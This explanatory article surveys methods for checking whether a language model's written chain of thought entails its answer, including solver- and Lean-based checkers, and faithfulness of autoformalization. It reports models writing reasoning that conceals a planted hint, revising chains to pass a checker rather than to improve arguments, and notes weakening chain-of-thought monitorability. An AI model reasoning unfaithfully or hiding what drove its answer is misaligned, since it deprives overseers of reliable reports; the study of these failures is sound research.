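# Checking whether a language model's written reasoning is sufficient for its answer

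## What it means for written reasoning to be sufficient for an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots built on these models often write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer a question. For a geometry problem, the model might state Pythagoras's theorem, work out the missing side of a triangle and add up the three sides. For a question about welfare law, it might give a claimant's age, state the rule and apply it. Writing the steps often improves the answers, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains before they reply or act.

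People also read the steps as the grounds for the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues looked at 1,000 papers from a single year that used chains of thought, and estimated that 244 treated the chain as a way of seeing how the model reaches its output. Among the papers on medical AI, the share was 38%. People who read a chain this way assume both that the steps make a good argument for the answer and that the model reached the answer through them. A chain can have either property without the other. The argument can be checked with logic, but finding out how the model reached its answer takes experiments on the model.

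### How written steps return to the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are typically short words or parts of longer ones. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the end of the sequence. The model then repeats the computation on the longer sequence. A reply of 300 words takes roughly 400 such rounds.

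Within a round, the model runs its computation through a stack of layers. It first turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer then computes new lists from those of the layer below. These numbers, one list for each layer and each position in the text, are the model's activations. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, one part of each layer (called attention) combines information from different positions, so the numbers at the word "qualifies" can depend on the word "Charlie" forty tokens earlier. Other parts process each position separately. Information therefore travels up the stack and from earlier positions to later ones, but never back down within a round. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the top layer's numbers at the last position.

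Once the model has written "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023", those words become part of its input, alongside the user's question. The model can use them when computing each later token, much as a person uses a figure jotted on paper, but nothing in its design forces it to. Attention can instead draw on the question itself, on a hint elsewhere in the conversation, or on activations at earlier positions that hold a result the model never wrote down.

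### Entailment, and two kinds of program that check it

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its system for checking chains of thought with an example about benefits. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for benefits. So Charlie qualifies in 2023.

Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are all true. The premises themselves may be wrong. If Charlie was really born in 1995, the conclusion still follows from the premises, but it may be false. A new statement can also contradict the premises ("Charlie does not qualify") or be consistent with them without following from them ("Bob is retired"). Feng and colleagues' system sorts every written step into one of these three classes. Steps that are merely consistent are the easiest for a human reader to accept by mistake,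 because they don't contradict anything else.

Strictly speaking, even Charlie's argument has a gap, because it never connects a birth year to an age. The missing premise is that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, which here is 2023 − 2005 = 18, under 21. Most readers supply this premise without noticing. That is harmless here, but readers can supply a false premise in the same way. Logical sufficiency therefore means that the written steps, together with acceptable premises that someone has stated, entail the answer.

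A solver, such as the program Z3, takes a set of formulas and checks whether they can all be true together. To test for entailment, one gives it the premises and the negation of the conclusion. For Charlie, these are the facts about him, the rule, the premise about ages, and the formula for "Charlie does not qualify". No situation makes all of these true, so the solver reports a contradiction, which establishes that the conclusion follows. If the premises had left out that Bob is a parent, the solver could have returned a situation in which everything else holds and Charlie does not qualify, such as one where Bob is the landlord. The search is automatic, but for some formulas about "every" or "some" object, a solver stops without a result. It also works only on formulas, so its result applies to the English only if the translation is right.

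A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks a proof that a person or another program has written in a formal language. A small core program accepts each step only if one of a fixed list of rules permits it. For Charlie, the proof would apply the benefits rule to him and then prove each of its conditions: he is under 21, he lives with Bob, and Bob is his parent. If the proof omits a condition, Lean rejects it. Proof assistants can express far more mathematics than solvers usually handle, but somebody has to find the proof, and the conclusion may follow even if nobody finds one.

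### Three questions about the same steps

Suppose a model has written the steps about Charlie and then answered that he qualifies. There are three things one might want to know.

- Do the steps entail the answer? If so, given stated and acceptable premises, they are logically sufficient.
- Would reading the steps make the model give the answer? They are causally sufficient if the model gives the answer when it has the question and the steps in front of it, and would not give it from the question alone.
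- Did the model's own computation use the steps? A step is load-bearing if the computation that produced this particular answer used the step's content to reach it.

Small changes to the example make each of these fail while the other two hold.

As an example of steps that do not entail the answer, suppose the user said that Charlie lives with Bob but not that Bob is his parent. Asked for an immediate answer, the model replies that it cannot tell. When allowed to write first, it writes that Charlie is at most 18, that he lives with Bob, and that a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies, and then it answers yes. The steps changed the model's answer, and its computation used the age and household stated in them, but they do not entail the answer because Bob may not be Charlie's parent.

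Causal sufficiency fails in a different case. Bob is again a parent in the text, so the steps entail the answer, but the conversation opens with an instruction to answer every benefits question with a plain yes or no. The model writes the steps, uses them and says yes. Given the same question and steps without that instruction, it replies that Charlie should contact the benefits office. The steps contributed to the original answer but were not enough to produce it by themselves.

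Now suppose a model does answer yes when given only the question and the steps, and would not do so without the steps. In the run being examined, however, the conversation also contained a note that a caseworker had already approved Charlie's claim, and the model copied its answer from the note. The model wrote a valid and persuasive argument, but its answer did not depend on any of the steps.

Suppose Bob is in fact Charlie's father in the variant where the user left that out. Charlie then qualifies in all three variants, and an examiner who compares answers with a key gives full marks each time. The examiner would also give full marks to a run in which the steps entailed the answer, were enough to produce it, and carried the computation. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the steps have any of these three properties.

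Real models also produce such mismatches. Barez and colleagues describe a case, documented in earlier work by Arcuschin and colleagues, in which a model calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13. The model later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides and gets the perimeter right. Following the written steps literally would give a different perimeter. The model got the 13 from some computation that the text does not contain.

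### Why the text alone cannot show whether the model used it

In the variant with the caseworker's note, the written steps are identical to those of a run in which the model relied on them, so a reader can't tell the two runs apart from the steps alone. Readers also can't count on the model to mention the note. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which the prompt posed a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote a multi-step derivation that ended in 4, inventing some of the arithmetic to get there. An analysis of the model's internals traced what had contributed to the output and found that the hint had driven the answer, while the intermediate steps had little effect. In tests with planted answers of this kind, two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hint only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively.

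We can learn somewhat more by altering the text. Barez and colleagues propose that an assertion was irrelevant if reversing it leaves the answer unchanged. In the Charlie example, we could change "at most 18" to "over 21". If the model still answers yes, it may never have used the step, or it may have used the written age in the original run and then, when given a wrong age, recalculated it from the 2005 birth year in the question. A changed answer is better evidence that the model can use the step, though it also comes from a new input with new activations.

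An investigator needs the activations of the original run to find out which route it took, and preferably a way to alter them and see whether the answer changes. The three questions therefore require very different levels of access. Anyone with the transcript can examine entailment. Testing causal sufficiency requires running the model on a chosen text, which a paying customer can often do. Testing whether a step was load-bearing requires access to the model's internals, and for the leading commercial models, mostly only the developer and the people it authorizes have that access.

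### When some of the reasoning has to be written

The transformer architecture gives one general reason to expect that an answer depends on at least some of the written steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) starts from the fact that information cannot move from a later layer to an earlier one within a single forward pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, one pass can perform only a limited number of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Later results can reach the earlier layers only if the model writes a token and reads it back in. If a task needs a longer series of dependent operations than one pass allows, the model must therefore send some intermediate results through the text, which serves as working memory.

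The limit applies only to serial work. Comparing a thousand applicants' ages with a threshold is a lot of work, but a transformer can do many of the comparisons in parallel because none depends on another. Planning is serial when each move depends on the result of the previous one.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make the argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the model's computation into elementary operations on one or two numbers and measure the longest path of such operations from one readable piece of text to the next. For a transformer with L layers, lists of D activations and a text of T tokens, this length grows at most in proportion to L(log T + log D). The logarithms appear because a computer can add numbers in pairs: eight numbers take three rounds of addition, and sixteen take four. For Gemma 3 27B,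 an open model from Google, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations. At the longest text the model accepts, the bound is 11,662 operations. These are upper bounds, and another arrangement of the same computation might have a shorter longest path.

Other designs loosen the constraint. In a recurrent network, which hands a running state from each position to the next, the bound grows in proportion to (L + T) log D, so a longer text allows longer unwritten computation. Some proposed models feed their final activations back in as input without turning them into words, so the text no longer limits unwritten computation. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, applied a closely related measure to models with published weights. They found that depth mostly tracks the number of layers and has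 grown slowly in recent years, but that designs that reason in activations could greatly increase it.

The argument is of limited help in checking a given chain. As Korbak and colleagues point out, it implies that some of the information the model uses is in the text. It does not show which steps carry that information or guarantee that a human reader can understand them, and other relevant reasoning may remain in the activations. It also does not apply to short problems. Charlie's case needs one subtraction, one comparison and one application of a rule, which fit within a single round, so a model could settle it before writing anything. The range of problems to which the argument does not apply may also be growing. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training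 has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes of architecture have the same effect. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported more generally that several properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening.

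## Checking whether the steps entail the answer, and finding missing premises

Checking entailment requires the transcript, the documents the question refers to, and a more exact definition of entailment than "the steps support the answer". A solver takes every formula it receives as given, so if a model's last step is "Charlie qualifies" and its answer is that he qualifies, the steps trivially entail the answer. A chain that contradicts itself entails every answer, because its steps can't all be true and therefore can't all be true while the answer is false.

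### An exact definition

Let Γ (gamma) stand for the premises. These are facts from the question, passages from the documents, and any background assumptions that someone has written down. The written steps are logically sufficient for an answer, given Γ, under these conditions:

- Each premise in Γ is acceptable to whoever relies on the check.
- The premises in Γ can all be true together.
- Γ and the earlier steps entail each step that the answer relies on.
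- Γ and those steps entail the answer.

Γ therefore entails the answer by itself, because entailment carries over from one step to the next. The intermediate steps add no logical information, but they divide a long derivation into pieces short enough for someone to check.

To test whether the written steps entail the answer, an automatic checker has to give the solver only what each step cites. Otherwise the solver can fill in missing reasoning. Suppose a model writes only that Charlie was born in 2005 and therefore qualifies. A solver given the benefits rule, the premise about ages and the facts about Bob will prove that Charlie qualifies, although the model wrote none of the reasoning in between.

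### How VeriCoT works through a chain

VeriCoT, built by Feng and colleagues, sorts reasoning steps into entailed, contradicted and merely consistent. It takes the steps in order and keeps a list of the formulas accepted so far. For each step it does the following.

1. **Formalize.** A language model translates the step into a formula, using names and relations already in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary lacks something, such as a way to talk about ages, a further prompt asks for new declarations and the translation starts again, up to three times. A step that still has no formula counts as "untranslatable".
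2. **Test for contradiction.** Z3 checks whether the stock entails the negation of the step. If it does, the system records a "contradiction".
3. **Test for entailment.** If the stock entails the step, the step joins the stock.
4. **Generate premises.** Otherwise a language model proposes premises from the question, the documents or common sense. The system translates them, throws out any that contradict the stock, and joins the rest together. If they close the gap, the premises and the step both enter the stock. If they don't, the step is "ungrounded".
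5. **Judge the premises.** Optionally, a language model judges whether each premise attributed to a document is really there, and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable.

A chain passes only if every step gets through, including steps the answer doesn't need.

Charlie's first step becomes this formula, where ∧ means "and":

F₁: birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie)

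The stock is empty at this point, so it cannot entail anything about Charlie. The system finds the same facts in the question and admits them as a premise. The second step becomes:

F₂: age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18

Nothing in the stock mentions ages. The language model proposes the missing premise about ages:

P₂: for all x and y, age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

F₂ follows from this and the birth year. The third step states the benefits rule for children aged 18 or younger. The source document has a broader rule:

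P₃: for all x, if age(x, 2023) < 21 and x lives with some y who is x's parent, then Qualifies(x)

Anyone 18 or younger is under 21, so P₃ entails the narrower rule the model wrote. Z3 can then derive the last step, Qualifies(charlie), without further premises.

If the model had written "Charlie is at most 15", the step would belong in the "consistent but not entailed" class. In the formulas Feng and colleagues print, P₂ bounds ages only from above, so it holds both if Charlie is 12, which makes the step true, and if he is 18, which makes it false. They are therefore wrong to remark that P₂ contradicts the step and that the system would report a contradiction.

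To get the contradiction, one needs a bound from below:

for all x and y, age(x, y) ≥ y − birthYear(x) − 1

The final 1 allows for people who have not yet had their birthday that year. Charlie must now be 17 or 18, which rules out 15. The printed algorithm would report a contradiction only if this lower bound were already in the stock before the second step, because it tests for contradiction before it generates premises. The stock contains nothing about ages at that point, so if the bound first appeared among the premises generated for that step, the algorithm would mark the step as ungrounded.

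The slip is small, and it is easy to make because everyone knows that a person born in 2005 was not 12 in 2023. But "contradiction" means that the claim is false if the premises are true, whereas "ungrounded" means only that the system found no support for it.

### What passing and failing tell us

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT on chains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote for three sets of questions. ProofWriter has artificial puzzles made of facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA has cases under US tax law. The figures for failed chains in this table are calculated from the other columns.

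| Test | Chains that passed | Correct answers among passed chains (precision) | Correct answers among failed chains | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | about 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | about 80% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | about 79% | 80.0% |

On ProofWriter, passing is a strong sign that the answer is correct. The researchers used only statements that the rules prove true or false, so random guessing would be right half the time, and failed chains did only somewhat better. On BioASQ, the gap between passed and failed chains is about four points, and only about 86 chains passed, so the difference could easily be chance. The SARA result is based on about 56 passing chains. BioASQ and SARA are the two sets that resemble ordinary professional questions.

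Almost all the passes depended on premises that the system had added, so the quality of those premises matters. When Feng and colleagues switched premise generation off, the pass rates fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. A language model judged that the documents supported 96.4% of the premises attributed to them on ProofWriter, 87.3% on BioASQ and 93.5% on SARA. It found 90.5%, 93.0% and 83.9% of the common-sense premises acceptable, respectively, and about four in five necessary for the step. These rates are high for single premises, but a chain needs all of its premises. If a SARA tax argument used four common-sense premises, each with an independent 83.9% chance of being acceptable, all four would be acceptable only about half the time.

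A check often fails for reasons other than faulty reasoning. In one ProofWriter puzzle, the model had to decide whether the mouse visits the rabbit. It wrote a correct argument: the mouse eats the tiger, so the tiger visits the mouse, so the mouse is big, so the mouse visits the rabbit. It also wrote that nothing else eats anything, which is false because the puzzle states that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT therefore rejected the chain as ungrounded. But the argument never uses the false statement, so the chain is sufficient for its answer by the definition above.

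In a tax case, the chain failed because the model wrote that there "might be jurisdictional implications", and the system could not express a possibility as a formula. The answer did not depend on this either. In a biomedical case, VeriCoT found that the claim that a channel could carry large drug polymers contradicted the channel's limit of 1,000 daltons per molecule. That looks like a real error, but the contradiction depends on a premise the system itself generated, that all such polymers weigh more than 1,000 daltons.

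A chain can also fail the check because the translation is faulty or the solver gives up. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) checked arithmetic reasoning with a simple type system and found that 40.9% of rejected attempts had the right answer.

When Feng and colleagues showed the model its failures and let it revise, pass rates rose by 8 to 15 points, while the share of correct answers changed by less than two points in either direction. Much of the revision seems to have made the text easier to verify without changing the answer. In the tax case, the model deleted the sentence containing "might". This is a reasonable edit, but someone who sees only the revised chain can't tell whether the model found a better argument or removed the part that failed the check.

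### Checking one step at a time

Other systems differ from VeriCoT in what they let the solver see and in what they do when a step fails.

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step while the model is still writing. The model has to divide each step into the context it relies on, an explanation that supplies unstated assumptions, and a conclusion. A solver then tests whether the context and explanation together entail the conclusion. One part of the step's score measures whether the assumptions are grounded and consistent, and the other depends on the solver's result. For the second part, an entailed conclusion gets full marks and a refuted one gets zero. A conclusion that the solver can neither prove nor refute gets partial credit, because it may just be too hard for the solver. The published rule has no separate score for a conclusion that lacks a premise.

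If the score is too low, the model rewrites the step using the solver's feedback. After two failed attempts, the system accepts the best-scoring version, so a finished chain may still contain unproved steps. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of problems with both a correct answer and a fully verified chain rose from 21.5% to 46.6%, and accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. With the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, the share with both rose from 9.2% to 32.8%, but accuracy rose by less than two points. Some of the increase in verified chains is to be expected, because the search selects for the same solver results that the researchers then count.

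*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) turns the chain into something like a computer program, in which each line must name the earlier lines it uses. A computer then recalculates the arithmetic, confirms that no line depends on a later one, and tests any constraint it can execute, such as a rule that a robot never enters a blocked square. For deductions in ordinary language, a language model judges whether the claim follows from the named premises, so a pass can depend partly on that model's judgment. The method helped most on tasks that required a lot of calculation. With a Qwen reasoning model, success on robot-planning tasks rose from 60.3% to 89.3%. On questions about family relationships, it reached 70.0%, while a simpler method in which the model questioned its own draft reached 70.3%.

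*Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) has a model write a tree of small derivations, each with a list of the statements it relies on. A theorem prover checks each derivation using only those statements. The system leaves out whatever it cannot formalize or prove, rather than counting it as an error. If the model answered "true" or "false", the system keeps that answer. If the model answered "uncertain", the prover tries to settle the question from the original premises and the accepted derivations.

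This policy is sensible for a tool that often fails for reasons unrelated to the argument. The prover accepted 93% of derivations, and the models' own answers were more often right when it accepted the whole tree. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, 87.4% of answers were right when the tree was fully accepted and 78.5% when it was partly accepted. But the policy also lets errors through. Given that Beijing is in northern China, a model concluded that it is not in southern China and labelled the statement "Beijing is located in southern China" false. The prover rejected the step because no premise rules out a city being in both. The system still kept the answer, though the correct label in the answer key was "uncertain".

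A prover that checks each derivation by itself can also accept steps that depend on rejected ones. In a problem about restaurant ratings, the prover rejected the steps that applied rules about restaurants to Subway, because the premise that Subway is a restaurant was missing. It accepted three later steps that depended on the rejected ones, because each followed from the statements it cited. On FOLIO, 12.8% of accepted derivations depended on a rejected one. To show that the answer follows from the premises, a checker has to trace it back to them through accepted steps only.

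The requirement that premises be consistent also mattered in practice. When the prover took over from an uncertain model, it gave 52 wrong answers across all the tests, and in 41 of these the formal premises contradicted each other. In one case, the translation had turned "either … or" into "one or both". The prover could prove anything from contradictory premises, so it reported the first answer it tried. Another 28 answers rested on contradictory premises but were correct by luck. On the hardest set, refusing to answer in such cases would have raised the share of correct takeovers from 78.4% to 96.4%. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) makes the general point that if a model omits a premise or adds inconsistent ones, the solver can return a valid result for a different problem. Separate checks are needed to establish that each formula matches the sentence it came from.

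### Why some premise always works

Suppose a model writes that Charlie was born on a Tuesday and concludes that he qualifies for benefits. The conclusion does not follow, but it would if we added the premise "if Charlie was born on a Tuesday, he qualifies". For any steps S and answer A, adding the premise "if S, then A" makes the argument valid, and the premise also passes a consistency test as long as S and A can be true together.

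Asking for the weakest premise that closes the gap always selects the trivial conditional, "if S, then A". A premise P, together with S, entails A exactly when P entails that conditional, so every premise that closes the gap is at least as strong as the conditional. Logic alone can't exclude the trivial conditional, so the checker also needs rules about where premises may come from and who accepts them.

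Asking a judge whether the conditional "if these steps, then this answer" is acceptable doesn't help much either. For a judge who has accepted the steps, this amounts to asking whether the argument is good, which the check was supposed to settle.

In practice the bad premise is usually less obvious. A language model asked to close the gap might write "children born in 2005 qualify", which sounds like a regulation. Models are good at writing such connecting premises on request. In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), the prompt tells a language model whether a claim follows from a premise or contradicts it, and the model writes intermediate statements to match. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), the prompt asks for two chains from the same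 premise, one leading to the claim and the other to a neutral or contradictory statement. These methods are useful for studying how people argue. For a checker, though, the existence of a plausible connecting premise is weak evidence for a conclusion if the same model can write one for the opposite conclusion.

Several restrictions reduce the problem. Any premise that the system attributes to a document must appear in that document, which a reader can check. LogicTrack's instructions allow only links based on language, such as synonyms and definitions, and forbid taking anything from the statement being tested. These rules exclude "children born in 2005 qualify", but if applied strictly, they would also exclude facts about the world that many good arguments depend on, such as the weight of drug polymers.

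In VeryTrace, one model reads only the question and lists the facts, assumptions and constraints, and another then translates the chain. Because the first model hasn't seen the argument, it can't tailor the assumptions to the conclusion. Compared with a version that did both jobs at once, this separation raised success on planning tasks from 88.4% to 94.7% but lowered it slightly on the family questions, from 70.7% to 69.3%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that such questions contain few explicit constraints to extract, so the extra pass may add noise. Nobody can list in advance all the common knowledge that an honest argument might need, so some premises will always have to be added later. A checker should at least mark these and show them to a person as assumptions the argument needs.

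### Lewis Carroll's regress

A demand to state every assumption can also go too far. In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, about an argument from geometry:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

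The Tortoise accepts A and B but says he does not yet accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, and Achilles writes it down. The Tortoise then points out that the argument now has three premises, and that someone might accept all three and still not see that Z follows. That person would need D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles keeps adding premises to his notebook and never reaches the conclusion.

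The usual lesson is that a rule of inference is a different kind of thing from a premise. A reasoner applies the rule "from P, and if P then Q, conclude Q" to statements. If we write the rule down as another premise, we still need a rule to apply it, so a checker that required a premise to justify every inference would never finish. In Z3 and Lean, the rules are part of the program.

Carroll's premise C and the trivial conditional that made the argument about Tuesday valid both have the form "if these premises, then this conclusion". C is true in every possible situation because A and B already entail Z, so adding it changes nothing. "If Charlie was born on a Tuesday, he qualifies" is false in some situations, so adding it makes a new claim about benefits. Provided the formulas capture the sentences, a solver can distinguish the two cases when given only the negated conditional. If it finds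 a contradiction, the conditional adds nothing to the argument. If it finds a situation in which the steps hold and the answer is false, the conditional is a substantive assumption that someone has to defend.

Language models, too, can have all the premises they need and still not draw the conclusion. In one of Canoğlu and Qara's examples, the premises entail in five steps that Bob is not green. The model correctly derived that Bob is smart, stopped there, and wrote that nothing connected Bob with being green. On their hardest set, models answered "uncertain" to 47.4% of the questions that had a definite answer. In 71% of those cases the prover accepted every step the model had written, so the reasoning lacked further inferences rather than extra premises.

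### Unstated assumptions in contracts

The limit for premises matters a great deal in law, where readers constantly fill gaps. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled examples from ContractNLI by strict entailment. ContractNLI is a collection of real non-disclosure agreements in which annotators had marked whether a clause supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither.

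Seventy-one examples moved from "entailment" to "neutral", and 18 from "contradiction" to "neutral". Only 18 moved out of "neutral". (The number of relabelled examples is 400 in the text, but the final labels in the table add up to 500.) In one example, the clause allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The statement is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. Strictly, the statement follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the clause does not establish that it does, though most readers would see the two as the same rule.

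The researchers then compared five language models with the solver Z3. When the models classified examples directly, their most common mistake was reporting entailment where the strict label was neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 20.3% of all examples. When the same model translated the text into logic and Z3 made the decision, the figure fell to 3.9%. In many cases where a model had supplied an assumption and answered "entailment", Z3 returned "neutral" because the formulas did not contain that assumption.

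The models also gave such answers when they had the formulas to work from. Wang and colleagues asked each model to classify the formal version as if it were running the solver, Z3, and then ran Z3 themselves. All five models sometimes reported entailment or contradiction where Z3 returned neutral. The rate ranged from 15.3% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding the cases in which Qwen's code was invalid lowers its rate to 28.6%. A model's statement that its conclusion follows formally therefore can't replace running the solver.

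For all five models, Z3 was less accurate overall than the model reading the same formulas, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that the solver was right and the model careless. Some of Z3's "neutral" results came from translations that had lost something the clause said. Translation can also add unstated assumptions. One model's formal version of a clause about returning materials included permissions and continuing obligations that appear nowhere in the text. Human annotators also had trouble telling entailment from neutral. Two people applying the strict definition agreed on 81% of examples and disagreed mostly about this distinction.

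Wang and colleagues suggest that when the result is "neutral", the solver should look for the smallest set of additional assumptions that would change it. A lawyer would then decide whether to accept them. This leaves the decision to someone qualified to make it and keeps the list short. But if the solver can add any formula, the smallest addition is again "if this clause, then this statement". The proposal works only if the candidate assumptions come from an independently compiled list, such as definitions elsewhere in the contract or settled rules of interpretation.

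### Good reasoning that fails the test

Much good reasoning does not entail its conclusion. Suppose the council's register lists Charlie at Bob's address, and the model concludes that Charlie lives with Bob. This inference is reasonable, and a benefits office would normally accept it. Then a letter shows that Charlie moved out in March. The register still lists him there, so the premise remains true, but we should now withdraw the conclusion.

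Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible. It isn't entailment, because if some premises entail a conclusion, adding new premises can't change that. A solver will therefore mark an argument "consistent but not entailed" if new information could defeat it while leaving its premises true. Inductive reasoning fails the test for the same reason. If 90 of 100 patients improved on a drug, the next one may still not improve. The solver returns the same result for both kinds of reasoning as it does for the argument about Tuesday, so the test can't distinguish a strong argument from a worthless one.

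Adding the premise "everyone lives where the register says" would make these arguments valid, but that premise is false. We could instead weaken the conclusion to "Charlie probably lives with Bob", which follows if we accept that the register is usually right and that his case is an ordinary one. The uncertainty is then about whether the premises are true. If premises entail a conclusion, the conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false, so the probability that it is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. With three premises, each 95% likely, the conclusion is at least 85% likely. With twenty such premises, this bound guarantees nothing, since twenty times 5% is 100%. Long chains therefore need either very reliable premises or evidence about how the errors are related.

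Often nobody has trustworthy probabilities. A different standard uses default rules, which hold unless there is evidence of an exception. The rule here would be: if the register lists someone at an address, and nothing in the record shows that they have moved, conclude that they live there. A checker can then ask three things of a chain:

- Does the answer follow from the facts together with the defaults that the chain uses?
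- Does anything in the record establish an exception to one of those defaults?
- Do other acceptable defaults, applied to the same record, lead to the opposite answer?

If the answers are yes, no and no, the steps support the answer but don't entail it. Solvers can do much of this checking because each question breaks down into ordinary tests of entailment and consistency. The result holds only for the record the checker searched, and a new document can reverse it. Someone also has to decide which defaults are acceptable, because an arbitrary default such as "people born on a Tuesday normally qualify" is as easy to write as the same rule without "normally".

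The step-by-step checkers described above do not yet apply this standard. Canoğlu and Qara note that defeasible reasoning would need its own translator and solver, and that they have not tested their method on it. Until someone builds such a check, a reader who sees a solver return "not entailed" for a medical or legal argument should look for the missing premise, then ask whether the argument needed to be deductive.

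## Whether the formal version says what the text says

Logical checks of this kind depend on translating the text into formulas. Language models now do much of this translation, which researchers call autoformalization. A translation is faithful if it has the same meaning as the original text, including any errors. Correcting mistakes during translation may be welcome in other settings, but here it would hide the errors that the check is meant to find.

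### Two failures that a proof assistant can expose

A reasoning step draws a conclusion from premises. Its formal version is a theorem statement, "if these premises hold, then this conclusion holds", which is either true or false. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the translation can go wrong. In error induction, a valid step becomes a false statement, and the checker reports the translator's mistake as an error in the reasoning. In silent correction, an invalid step becomes a true statement, and the checker misses the error.

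In one example of error induction, a step correctly claimed that a³ + b³ + c³ = 3 for the three solutions a, b and c of the equation x³ + 3x − 1 = 0. The version produced by a translation model called Herald required only that a, b and c be complex numbers with abc = 1. The claim is then false, for instance for 1, −1 and −1, whose cubes add up to −1.

Silent correction can be blatant. Given the false step "2 × 54 = 118", the model StepFun wrote a theorem with the correct value, 108. Other cases are harder to spot:

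- A step assumed that 3ˣ = 5 for a real number x and concluded that 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the correct value is 45. The model Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is impossible and anything follows from it, including the 51.
- A step claimed that 1/(n² + 5n + 4) equals 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)), which is false because the second product is n² + 5n + 6. The model Qwen Plus declared n to be a natural number. Lean rounds division of natural numbers down, so both sides become 0 and the equation holds.
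- A step claimed that a customer's change is the amount paid plus the total cost. Claude Opus 4.7 listed that equation among the premises, and a prover then derived it from itself.

All of these theorems are true in Lean, so to notice the problem, a reader has to compare each Lean statement with the English, including details such as the type of a variable.

### Why preserving validity is not enough

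A translator can turn every valid step into a true statement and every invalid step into a false one and still be a bad translator, as Cornish and colleagues show. Their example maps every valid step to 0 = 0 and every invalid step to 0 = 1, so its output contains nothing from the text. Besides the two errors of making valid steps false and invalid steps true, they therefore identify a third failure, semantic drift, in which the formal statement has the right truth value but a different meaning.

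The formula in VeriCoT's printed example differs slightly from the text. The English conclusion is that Charlie qualifies in 2023, but the formula is Qualifies(charlie), without a year. The formal version of the benefits rule also leaves the year out of its conclusion, so the inference remains valid and Z3 returns the right result. But another chain might wrongly conclude that Charlie qualifies in 2030, when he will be at least 24. If the translator drops the year again, Z3 will prove Qualifies(charlie) from the facts about 2023, and the check will miss the error.

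### Testing translators on deliberately broken steps

To measure the two failures, Cornish and colleagues started from 1,179 chains of mathematical reasoning that human experts had found free of errors. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to olympiad questions. The researchers divided the chains into 12,784 steps, each paired with the earlier steps it depended on. They then had GPT-5.2 make each step false with as small a change as possible. Three language models judged 97.8% of the changes effective. On a sample of 219, human annotators agreed with one of these judges 95.9% of the time.

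Each translator then turned both versions of every step into Lean statements without proofs, and a separate model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, tried to prove each statement and its negation. The researchers counted a refuted translation of an original step as error induction, and a proved translation of a broken step as silent correction. Statements that the prover could neither prove nor refute counted as neither, so a weak prover makes the measured rates too low.

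The test covered four small models trained to formalize mathematics (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun) and four larger general-purpose ones (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen Plus, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7). All four specialized models often silently corrected false steps. Of these, Goedel translated valid steps best, but it also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training models to produce correct Lean.

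The general-purpose models silently corrected fewer steps, but the models compared also differed in size and in their prompts. The general-purpose models were instructed not to correct mathematical errors and were shown two false statements translated as written. Some of their advantage may come from that instruction.

The researchers repeated the test on the specialized models with mechanical edits, such as changing a number or swapping an operator. The ranking stayed the same, but on the harder sets the share of Goedel's translations that the prover could prove rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. They attribute the rise to the errors being easier to notice and correct. Part of it could also come from mechanical edits that leave a step true, as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd".

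### A correct Lean proof from a wrong argument

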